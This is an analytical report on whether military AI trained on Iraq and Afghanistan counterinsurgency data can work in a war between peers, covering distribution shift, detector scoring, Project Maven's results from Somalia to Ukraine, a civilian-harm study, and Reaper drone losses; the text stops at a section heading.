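# Counterinsurgency Data and Military AI for War Between Peers

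## What the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded, and how a war between peers differs

Counterinsurgency is a campaign against armed groups that live among civilians and avoid open battle. The United States and its allies fought two long ones, in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and in Iraq from 2003 to 2011, and returned to Iraq in 2014 to fight the Islamic State (ISIS), which by then held whole cities. Most of their modern combat data comes from these campaigns, including drone video, reports of bombs and ambushes, phone and fingerprint records, and hospital charts. Developers have used parts of this data to build and test military AI.

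The same armed forces now prepare mainly for war against a peer military, an opponent with comparable forces, including air defences, jamming (radio noise that drowns out an enemy's signals), long-range weapons and massed formations. Russia and China are the usual examples. Critics argue that AI models built on the older data will fail in such a war. Their argument covers both targeting models, which are trained to detect, identify or rank possible targets, and decision-support systems, which give commanders or staff analyses, forecasts or recommendations and leave the decision to them. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and early ones ran on decision trees that people built by hand. Newer ones learn from data, so it matters where the data came from.

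### The turn towards peer opponents

The US Army published its best-known counterinsurgency manual, Field Manual 3-24, in December 2006. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, the decision to rebuild for large conventional battles came after 2015. In October 2017 a new edition of Field Manual 3-0, the Army's main manual on operations, put "large-scale combat operations" at its centre. This is the doctrinal term for high-intensity conflict, meaning sustained fighting between large conventional forces. In January 2018 the National Defense Strategy ranked competition between states above terrorism as the first concern of US security. The Army revised Field Manual 3-0 in October 2022 and again in March 2025, keeping large-scale combat at its centre both times.

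The change was abrupt enough to worry people who had fought the earlier wars. *Lessons From the Long War* (Griffiths, 2019) described an Army that was closing its institute for peacekeeping and stability operations, had indefinitely postponed its own history of the war on terror, and risked losing what it had learned. The archive stayed as it was, and *In Defense of Data* (Waterman, 2020) argued that the Pentagon was investing in AI to prepare for war with peers while giving too little attention and money to the datasets that AI depends on.

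### What the wars left on file

Full-motion video is continuous video from an aircraft or drone watching one area. Air Force crews flying Predator and Reaper drones collected much of it to protect patrols, catch people burying bombs, and follow individuals before a raid or strike. With aircraft taking turns, a unit could keep one house in view for days. Analysts used that time to establish a pattern of life, meaning the regular movements and habits of people in a place. The military collected far more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to search it with software. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the project let the military exploit such video "at an enterprise scale".

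An incident report is a short military record of one event, such as a bomb or an ambush, with its time and place. The unit on the spot usually filed it, and staff officers used the accumulated reports to brief commanders and choose safer routes. Economists later found broader patterns in them. Task & Purpose's *What Can An Academic Tell American Soldiers In The Field?*, a book excerpt, describes how Radha Iyengar briefed officers in Afghanistan on one such pattern. When units of ISAF, the NATO-led force there, killed civilians, attacks on ISAF rose and stayed higher for fourteen weeks. *Raven Sentry* recounts how intelligence staff in Afghanistan built an AI system in 2019 and 2020 to help predict attacks. Incident reports exist only where somebody was present to write them, so a district with no incidents on file may have been peaceful or may have had no patrols.

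Phone and biometric records were used to identify individuals in a population. Intelligence agencies and special operations units intercepted calls and located handsets. Soldiers with portable scanners took fingerprints, iris images and photographs from detainees, job applicants and villagers, and laboratories compared the prints with those on bomb fragments. The results went into a cycle called F3EAD (find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate), in which material from one raid leads to the next target. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location*, Al Nahyan (2019) examined which of those steps AI could improve in counterinsurgency specifically.

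Medics and surgeons recorded casualties' wounds, treatment and outcomes, and the military medical service pooled the records in a trauma registry so that doctors could improve care. Most of the entries were for patients evacuated by helicopters that could reach the wounded at little risk.

Hardly anyone gathered this data to train a model, and it is an incomplete record of the wars. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported on a Defense Science Board study that quoted a senior intelligence officer as saying that 80 percent of the useful operational data for counterinsurgency came from outside the established intelligence organisations. Some of the data that did reach the databases was wrong. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, recall that in 2014 the US command for the Middle East expected Iraqi troops to hold the city of Mosul against a few thousand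 ISIS fighters. The Iraqi rolls included "ghost soldiers", men who gave up half their pay to stay away, and the city fell.

### The two kinds of war side by side

The largest difference is whether the airspace is uncontested, meaning that aircraft and drones can stay as long as they like because the enemy cannot shoot them down or jam them. The campaign against ISIS was the most conventional fighting of the later years, with front lines and city battles, but US aircraft still had one of the most permissive settings they could expect, according to another War on the Rocks article. Even so, according to the same article, preplanned strikes struggled to keep up, and such problems would be far more acute against a capable enemy. RAND (2021) studied the same air war, from August 2014 to March 2019, for insights into fighting both non-state groups and near-peers, so it is also reasonable to think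 that some lessons carry over.

According to an essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, an hour or a day here or there seldom changes the larger mission in counterinsurgency but could make a significant difference in large-scale combat. US air staffs have traditionally planned each day's sorties on a cycle of about 72 hours, which works better for striking buildings than for striking missile launchers that drive away after firing.

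Jamming and deception predate the debate over military AI. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their signals and find supply convoys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) rates that project as mildly successful at best and easy for the enemy on the ground to spoof. More recently, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, and fairly basic jamming defeated them. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the statistics of combat, thinks losses in ground fighting between peers may be about as high as US losses in the Second World War, and possibly higher.

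| | Iraq and Afghanistan | War between peers |
|---|---|---|
| Size and type of target | One person, a car, a house, a buried bomb, usually among civilians | Armoured columns, artillery, air-defence batteries, ships, headquarters and depots, many of them at once |
| Control of the air | Uncontested for most of the period; some danger to low-flying helicopters | Both sides can shoot down aircraft and drones |
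| Time available to watch | Days or weeks over one place, with drones in relay | As long as the drone survives and the target stays put, which may be minutes |
| Tempo of strikes | A day's delay often mattered little, as War Room observes | Hours can matter; many targets compete for the same weapons |
| Jamming | Mostly by US forces, against radio-triggered bombs | By both sides, against drone links, satellite navigation and radios |
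| Deception | Fighters dressed as civilians, hid weapons and changed phones | Decoys, dummy vehicles, camouflage and false radio traffic, with a state's budget behind them |
| Losses | About 7,000 US military deaths in two decades | Possibly on the scale of the Second World War, per the Dupuy Institute; that war killed about 405,000 US service members in under four years |

The right-hand column is partly a forecast, since the United States has not fought a peer in the age of digital records. The left-hand column covers several kinds of fighting. In the spring of 2003 Iraq still had an army with tanks and air-defence missiles, and the battles for ISIS-held cities were very different from a patrol in rural Afghanistan.

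### How a model takes on the conditions of its data

Suppose a team wants a targeting model that finds armed pickup trucks in drone video.

1. The developers choose footage. What they have comes from a steady aircraft over dry, open country, so nearly every example shares that angle, light and background.
2. People label it by drawing a box around each truck and naming it. They can label only what occurs in the footage. If no air-defence launcher ever drove past, the model gets no example of one.
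3. Training software adjusts the model's internal numbers again and again to reduce its average error on the labelled frames. Any feature that lowers the error will serve, whether or not it belongs to the truck. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, retells a well-known case in which a classifier told huskies from wolves very reliably, until researchers found that it was going by the snow in the background.
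4. The developers hold back some labelled footage and test the model on it. The held-back part comes from the same war, so any such shortcut still works and the score is high.
5. A unit takes the model to another war, where the shortcut may no longer hold. The old score gives no warning of this.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Formally, if x is an input (a video frame) and y is the right answer (truck or no truck), the pairs in training and testing come from one probability distribution, P(x, y), and the pairs in use come from another. Data is representative when its mix of conditions matches the mix in use. In an example from *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston would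 not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany, where the land looks very different.

A little arithmetic shows why the mix matters. A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here each a is the model's accuracy under one condition, and each w is the share of cases that fall under it. In an invented example, a model is right 95 percent of the time on clear, steady video and 60 percent of the time on broken, jammed video. If 95 percent of the test video is clear, the model scores 93 percent. In a war where only 40 percent is clear, the same model scores 74 percent. Anyone who knows both accuracies can make this correction without new tests. It is harder to correct for a condition that never occurred in the old war. Its weight in the test was zero, so nobody has measured the model's accuracy under it, and reweighting the old results cannot provide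 that number.

Shift can also make a model's alarms more reliable. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of real military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, only about 15 percent of its alarms are correct, because civilian vehicles far outnumber hostile ones. In an area where half the vehicles belong to an enemy army, about 95 percent are correct. But if the enemy parks two dummy launchers beside each real one, and the detector flags 80 percent of the dummies, only about 36 percent of its alarms on launchers and dummies are correct. The change of area made targets more common, whereas the dummies made a launcher-shaped object less likely to be a real launcher, which no peacetime count of vehicles would have revealed.

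### The argument and its weakest premise

The case against relying on the old data runs as follows.

1. The data from Iraq and Afghanistan reflect particular conditions: uncontested airspace, small targets, long watching times, few losses.
2. A war against a peer changes those conditions.
3. Models fail when the conditions behind their data change.
4. Therefore good results from the old wars do not certify a model for the new one.

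Different writers make different parts of this argument. Military writers, such as those in War on the Rocks and the Dupuy Institute, make the second point, about forces and tactics rather than software. The third comes mostly from people who write about AI in general terms. Jules Hurst states it most directly in an essay collected in Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025): "Any deviation in operational conditions from training conditions impacts algorithmic accuracy." Probasco and colleagues write that AI systems are "prone to fail" in settings meaningfully different from their training data, and add that combat data is scarce. Pfaff warns that systems can "fail as the operational environment diverges from the training dataset". Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) come closest to combining these points in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*.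 They write that no data exists for future wars and that "it is arguable whether the wars of the past would be useful", and conclude that only artificial data can fill the gap.

Soldiers argued about whether the lessons of one war apply to another before AI was involved. According to a second War Room essay, advocates of counterinsurgency in the mid-2000s applied lessons from Malaya in the 1950s and from Vietnam to Iraq, and argued that the Army was failing there because it ignored them. The Dupuy Institute describes a researcher, Zanella, who examined the Army's methods for estimating how many troops a campaign needs. He judged them useful only in situations that "mirror the conditions represented by each model", and found that the wars of his day no longer matched those conditions.

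The first two premises are fairly safe. The third is the most doubtful, at least while it contains the word "fail". Breaking Defense's *AI In The Grey Zone* (2020) reported the opposite view, that AI built to hunt terrorists can also help track Russian and Chinese targets, and that the team behind Project Maven was already adapting its technology to do so. This view has some merit, because trucks look much the same from above in any country. But the article applies it especially to the "grey zone" between peace and open war, where drones can often still fly unharmed, and doesn't address the harder case of open war between peers.

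Some data come from outside the old archive. By 2019 US Pacific Air Forces was collating tens of millions of radar contacts and other data to learn what normal air traffic over the Pacific looks like, so that staff could spot an abnormal event such as an impending attack (Government Executive, 2019). These data come from a region where a peer operates, but they were recorded in peacetime, and the first day of a war would bring a large distribution shift. Some current tools hardly depend on combat records. Anthropic's language model Claude, which learned from general text, now helps to rank potential targets in the Maven Smart System, the US military's intelligence analysis platform, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). Hurst himself made an exception for zero-shot learning, in which a model recognises a kind of object without labelled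 examples of it. He called it immature, but general-purpose models now do it routinely. The first premise needs restating for such models, but the question of where anyone tested them remains.

Retraining means updating a model with new labelled examples so that it works in new conditions. Pfaff thinks it is a reasonable basis for trusting image classifiers, because a person can look at the picture and see whether the model was right. He does not extend that to systems that forecast or propose plans, whose answers nobody can check in advance. Retraining also takes time, and the new examples arrive only once the fighting has begun. Solly and Tarshish, writing for CEPA, say that simple changes may disrupt a data-dependent system for long enough to give the enemy an opening.

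The conclusion does not need the strong form of the third premise, only the weaker claim that accuracy may change by an unknown amount when conditions change. A model might perform just as well against a peer, but results from Afghanistan would not have shown it. The weaker claim is very broad, however, and applies equally to a move from Iraq to Afghanistan, or from one summer to the next. Insurgents kept changing their bombs, and according to *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, adaptation and investment worth tens of millions of dollars countered a US programme against roadside bombs that cost billions a year. Conditions shifted throughout these wars, yet armies went on using what they had learned, sometimes with good reason. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each task, according to which inputs a model depends on and how easily a peer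 could alter them. An army can change its radio habits overnight but needs longer to change the shape of its tanks, although camouflage netting may be enough to disguise it.

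## Project Maven: image recognition taken from Somalia and Afghanistan to Ukraine

Project Maven is the best-known case of targeting models moving from one kind of war to another. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and US forces later used its models in Somalia, Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. The project's budget is secret, and for years reporters have been unable to learn about it through freedom-of-information requests. Most of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. Reviews of the book and interviews with her repeat the same findings, so three sources that give the same number may all be relying on her reporting.

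### Why a project about China began elsewhere

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved Maven with China in mind. Manson told The Wire China, an online magazine, that Work believed China had spent ten years studying the US military's weak points and that US aircraft carriers were becoming vulnerable. In Bateman and Manson's podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), she says he feared a war fought partly through satellites and without control of the air. He wanted AI to help find targets faster, and later to run uncrewed weapons.

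According to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), the Pentagon took a project it had already funded to apply AI to satellite images and redirected it to drone video. The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who ran Maven from day to day until late 2021. Drones were flying over Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan every day, and analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 percent of what the cameras recorded. Software that helped them might save lives immediately. Nothing comparable was coming in from the Pacific, where the US command was slow to accept AI at all. So Maven's founders started with the data they could get, knowing it came from a different war.

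One of Cukor's colleagues first paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model on unclassified drone footage, as Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work was impressed, approved the project in April 2017 and asked for AI in the field by the end of the year. Cukor also wanted speed, and argues in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, that the only way to improve military AI is to use it in real wars before it is reliable. Many of the known results therefore come from live operations, where nobody had a complete list of what was on the ground.

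### Gathering and labelling the video

The military had several years of old drone video, but Maven could use hardly any of it because the recordings were stored in cupboards, in forms that the team couldn't feed into current systems. Staff had to persuade one organisation after another to let them collect new video, including footage from helicopters. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, whereas The Wire China describes much of the early material as Middle Eastern. The two accounts may refer to different models.

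People then had to label the footage. Maven first asked for volunteers from the armed services, but they labelled inconsistently and got so bored that they scrawled swearwords on the images. Commercial firms did better, though not uniformly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a contract worth $700 million for labelling alone.

Inconsistent labels directly harm a model. If one person draws a box around a distant figure and another leaves a similar figure unmarked, the training software rewards a detection in the first picture and penalises the same detection in the second. A single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), another review of the book. In video at 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames last under six minutes and show the same road in the same light,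 so labellers have to pick frames from many flights to get variety.

### How a detector works and what its scores count

A detector of this kind treats a video as a series of still pictures. For each one it produces a list of boxes, and each box carries a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. During training, software compares these boxes with the ones that people drew. It commonly measures the fit as

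overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

A box with the right label and an overlap above one half usually counts as a hit. Training adjusts the model to produce more hits, fewer wrong labels and fewer boxes around nothing. In use, an operator sees only the boxes with confidence above a threshold. Lowering the threshold shows the operator more real trucks, but also more rocks mislabeled as trucks.

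A detector therefore needs at least two scores:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all the real objects in view

A detector's recall and precision can differ widely. Suppose 100 trucks appear in some footage, and a detector marks 80 of them along with 100 other things that aren't trucks. Its recall is 80 percent, because it found 80 of the 100 trucks, but its precision is 44 percent, because only 80 of its 180 marks are trucks. A press report could call either number the detector's "accuracy". It could also use that word for how often a model correctly names an object that somebody has already found for it, which is an easier task.

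Working on one frame at a time also makes the display unstable. In video at 30 frames per second, a detector that finds a walking man in 80 percent of frames will miss him in an average of six frames every second. Manson told Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the first boxes flickered on and off this way and distracted the people who had to watch them.

### Results in Somalia and Afghanistan

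Maven's software reached US special operations forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The team chose the site because it already knew a commander there and because a failure in Somalia would upset fewer people than one in Iraq. The operators soon disconnected the software because it flickered, marked far too many things, and worked poorly with the base's older computer systems.

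Maven then sent somebody who knew the work of drone analysts to sit with them and help adjust the software. One choice was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts began to use the detections again, and during one live raid the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen. Even so, Kraus writes, the detections were wrong more than half the time, so precision was below 50 percent. This is one of the few Maven figures with a clear meaning, because it is a share of detections.

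A much better figure was circulating at the time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a Defense One report that, about a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. The magazine did not define accuracy. The two figures could describe the same detector, as in the truck example, but they more likely come from different footage.

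By the end of 2018, Maven had spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. The models used in Somalia had labelled clouds as flying school buses, and those in Afghanistan labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that the models improved and eventually reached "success rates" of 70 percent in Afghanistan, but the review does not explain what counted as a success.

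Nobody knew whether this was better or worse than a person would do, because the Pentagon had never measured how well its analysts found things in video. The Maven team also thought the comparison somewhat unfair, since software could search far more ground than any analyst and flag what it found for a person to check. In one case, an analyst noticed a shepherd just before a drone strike, 40 seconds after he had come into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This suggests that the software could save lives, but it was a single clip, replayed after the event by people who knew that the shepherd was there. It also doesn't show how often the software would mistake other things, such as bushes, for people on an ordinary day.

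A correct detection can also contribute to a bad decision. In October 2019 US forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and his friends were farm workers driving home. Two of the friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account. If it is true, any test of the detector's precision would still have counted the detection as a success, because the detector correctly identified a vehicle and cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters.

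### The Airwars study of Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published Shabibi's study of what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. These are its main numbers, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary:

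| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 in the first period to 0.52 in the second. At the earlier rate, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for only 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is even weaker evidence. One in seven of the first period's 64 strikes is about nine, and with numbers that small the change could easily be chance.

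The strikes may have become more frequent partly because of Maven, which was meant to find more targets and find them faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes and let lower-ranking commanders approve them. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

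Using December 2017 as the dividing line is another weakness. If the operators at Baledogle disconnected the software soon after it arrived, some of the strikes in the "after" period were carried out without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not separate them from the others, and says it is nearly impossible to establish what part AI played.

The counts are also uncertain. According to *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars rates a report of civilian deaths as "fair" when at least two credible sources support it and US forces were probably or certainly active nearby, which does not establish that they caused the deaths. It uses "confirmed" only when the force involved has accepted responsibility. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, questioned attributing a strike to the United States because a report mentioned "international partners", when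 other countries also had forces in Somalia. The official figures are hardly more reliable. In early 2020 the US command for Africa acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

The study therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian deaths. Its more modest finding, which Shabibi (2026) states at the start of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair challenge to claims that it did. It also matters for the wider argument about old data, which tends to rest on the assumption that models worked well in the wars they came from. Maven was unreliable from the start in Somalia, even though developers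 had local footage to train on and nobody was jamming the drones.

### The Philippines

The clearest test of how the models performed in a new place was in the Philippines. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that success rates fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent there, because people were walking in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent "or lower", and that the objects differed as well as the background. Neither account defines the success or accuracy rate or gives the number of images.

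The models' success rate fell by more than half in the Philippines, where American drones could fly much as they did in Afghanistan. US forces there were not fighting a peer military and faced no armoured columns, and nobody suggests that jamming or decoys caused the drop.

The models may have learned to find a person partly by contrast with pale ground, much as the classifier in Pfaff's example learned to find wolves by the snow. The first generation of Maven models also did poorly on new terrain in general, with detection accuracy below 30 percent and at times below 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Manson's book. The summary omits the locations and the method used to calculate the figures.

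### Ukraine in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had people in Germany using Maven to look for Russian forces. The project had been training models on satellite photographs since 2020, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. It no longer had Google's models, which US forces had used in Afghanistan. Google had let its contract end in 2019 after protests by its staff, and the small company that took over the models stopped the work when Apple bought it in early 2020. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team cut more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

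The remaining models still did badly. According to The Wire China, they couldn't recognise tanks, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for judging whether a strike had worked. They also failed to find objects in snow. "Detection scores" fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Manson does not say whether these scores measure recall, precision or a mixture of the two.

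Staff then gathered new satellite images, many showing the long line of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. They sent them to the companies that supplied the models, including Microsoft and Amazon, and asked for better versions. Manson told Bateman that engineers retrained the models overnight. She told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both statements can be true if each round of training took a night and the army needed many rounds. By May, about three months into the war, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a phrase that let American officials avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

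Those totals measure output, including work by human analysts, and nobody has published how many of the points were real Russian positions. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, searching an area 10 kilometres by 10 would produce about a thousand false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many real vehicles are there and how quickly an analyst can dismiss a mistake.

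A direct comparison with people finally appeared in 2024. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, a Kyiv Independent article, cites Bloomberg's finding that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which draws on the same Bloomberg reporting, describes the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps and refers to "objects" rather than tanks. Both sources give the share that each side got right, which sounds like recall, but neither explains how the test treated false alarms or how long the analysts had for each image.

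The figures for Maven do not form a single series:

| Setting | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat trials, 2017 | About 80% | "Accuracy", undefined | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, from December 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Precision, below 50% | Kraus |
| New terrain, first models | Below 30%, at times below 10% | "Detection accuracy", undefined | Bot Mutiny |
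| Afghanistan | 70% | "Success rate", undefined | *The AI that transformed American warfare* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | "Success rate" or "accuracy", undefined | *The AI that transformed American warfare*; The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10 to 30% | "Detection scores", undefined | The Wire China |
| Comparison published in 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for soldiers | Share of tanks correctly identified; false alarms not mentioned | York |
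| The same, in snow | 30% for Maven | As above | York |
| Ukraine, well after 2022 | Ten per square kilometre | Incorrect detections by area | *The AI that transformed American warfare* |

Only the Afghanistan and Philippines figures are reported to come from the same models, so the table can't be read as a single trend that falls from 80 percent to 10 and then rises to 60.

### How much of the drop came from the kind of war

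Several things changed at once between Afghanistan and Ukraine, and only some of them had to do with Russia being a peer military.

Tanks are the clearest case. Insurgents in Somalia and Afghanistan had hardly any, so footage from those wars contained few tanks to label. It contained almost no wrecked ones, which is why the model had trouble with tanks that were missing their turrets. These failures came from the kind of war in the footage, but they were avoidable. Russian tanks had been on show at parades and exercises for decades, and the United States could have photographed them from above and labelled the images before the invasion.

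Snow would have caused the same difficulty in a counterinsurgency campaign in Ukraine in February, so the problem is unrelated to whether the enemy is a peer. The mountains of Afghanistan are deep in snow every winter, and a model trained on enough winter footage from there would have had some exposure to it.

York's figures allow a rough estimate of how much snow alone matters, because the object is a tank and the task is the same in both cases, yet Maven's accuracy falls from about 60 percent to 30 in snow. The effect is larger if the 60 percent is an average that already includes some snowy images. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* also attributes a drop below 30 percent to the weather, but in deserts such as western Iraq, where the look of the ground can change abruptly. If Newswav is right, a model could lose half of its accuracy from a change in weather within Iraq.

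The role of the change from drone video to satellite images is less clear. A satellite photograph shows a vehicle from almost straight above and usually in much less detail than drone video, so a model trained on one will not necessarily work on the other. The army relied on satellites in Ukraine largely because it could not fly its drones over the Russian columns, a restriction that did result from the kind of opponent. But Maven had been training satellite models for two years, so the models that failed in 2022 may never have depended on drone video from Afghanistan, and no published account identifies them.

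This makes it difficult to attribute the Ukrainian results to peer war in particular. Scores in Ukraine were between 10 and 30 percent, but they had already been 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the opponent was not a peer. Separating the causes would require testing the same model on pickup trucks in snow and on tanks in a desert. No results from such a test are public.

The numbers do not cover a peer's deliberate countermeasures. Newswav lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven, but gives no figure for decoys. Jamming would have had little effect on a satellite photograph of a road near Kyiv. Some of the most important differences between the two kinds of war were therefore barely tested in Ukraine, at least in any form the public can examine.

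Retraining worked, and that counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. Models that could not find a tank in February were helping to find dozens of possible targets a day by May. But the conditions for retraining were unusually good. The United States was not at war, and its satellites and the companies' data centres could work undisturbed. The column outside Kyiv stood largely still for days on a known road, so a person labelling the pictures could be fairly sure that a row of dark shapes was Russian vehicles. An enemy that attacked satellites or dispersed its forces would make such pictures scarcer. Manson points out that three months could also be too long in the opening days of a war, when an army most wants the speed that AI is supposed to give it.

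The case strongly supports the argument's weaker claim, that a good result in one war does not show a model will work in another. The Philippines alone is enough to establish this. The case gives much less support to the idea that war between peers is what makes these models fail, because a new landscape reduced performance by a comparable amount, and the solution was to add images of the specific place and equipment. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, since a model that could finally detect Russian tanks in Ukraine would be of little use in the Taiwan Strait.

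## Drone surveillance when the enemy can shoot back

In a war between peers, much of the drone video that US forces relied on in Iraq and Afghanistan would be unavailable, as it was over the Russian columns in Ukraine. Replacement images would come less often and from different angles, which is a large change for a model trained on video.

### What continuous video provides

The Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are slow propeller aircraft that a crew on the ground flies by satellite link. The drone circles while the crew keeps the camera on one house or road. According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, a Reaper's engine failed in 2025 while a crew from a squadron in South Dakota was flying it back from a 19-hour mission.

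In May 2026 the Air Force was flying 56 combat lines, or patrols that drones maintain in relay, around the clock worldwide, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). If each line sent back one unbroken stream, that would make 1,344 hours of video a day. These patrols depended on uncontested airspace, since a slow aircraft that circles one spot for hours is an easy target for anyone with a suitable missile.

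In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, names two established military uses of computer vision. Change detection compares a new picture of a place with older ones, and persistent monitoring follows an object through space and time.

Software follows a car through video in two steps. A detector draws a box around the car in each frame, and a tracker predicts where the box should be in the next frame and links it to the nearest box there. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car moves only 56 centimetres between frames, so its boxes in consecutive frames overlap almost completely. The tracker can therefore follow one white car among a hundred without recognising anything special about it. If the detector misses the car for half a second, the car moves only about eight metres, and the tracker can usually pick it up again.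 The linked sightings might show that the car left a certain house, stopped at a workshop and drove back.

### Reaper losses over Yemen and Iran

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks in the spring of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Together, the aircraft were worth more than $200 million. Inquirer Plus (2025) gives the dates as 31 March and 3, 9, 13, 18, 19 and 22 April.

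The losses disrupted the kind of surveillance that had worked in Iraq and Afghanistan. US commanders had hoped to control the air over Yemen within 30 days and then begin a second phase, using drones to watch senior Houthi leaders so that US forces could kill them. Officials told Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen of CNN that the losses were making it hard to start that phase. The Houthis are not a peer military, so an armed group with air-defence missiles can also threaten drones.

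Losses were much heavier in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By 17 March the United States had lost more than a dozen Reapers, some to Iranian missiles and some to fire that hit them on the ground, according to ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026). By 9 April it had lost 24, according to a news report that the Congressional Research Service cited and Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026) repeated. In July a US official said that Iran had shot down 30, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). On 13 August the Washington Post reported at least 45 losses, about a quarter of the roughly 185 Reapers the US military owned before the war, in an article that also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of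 its Reaper drones* (2026).

These figures don't all cover the same losses. The July figure includes only drones that Iran shot down, while the August figure includes every loss, among them an unknown number of Reapers that crashed after their communications link failed. The official who described those crashes did not say whether jamming had caused them. The Washington Times (2026) had already reported a total of 45 in June, but only 28 of those were lost in the Iran war, and the other 17 were lost over nine years of clashes with the Houthis.

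The United States lost 24 Reapers in the first 40 days, or one every 40 hours, and then 21 more in the next 126 days. Losses may have slowed because weaker Iranian air defences made the drones safer, or because the drones flew less. It is impossible to tell which without the number of hours flown.

### What the Air Force has decided

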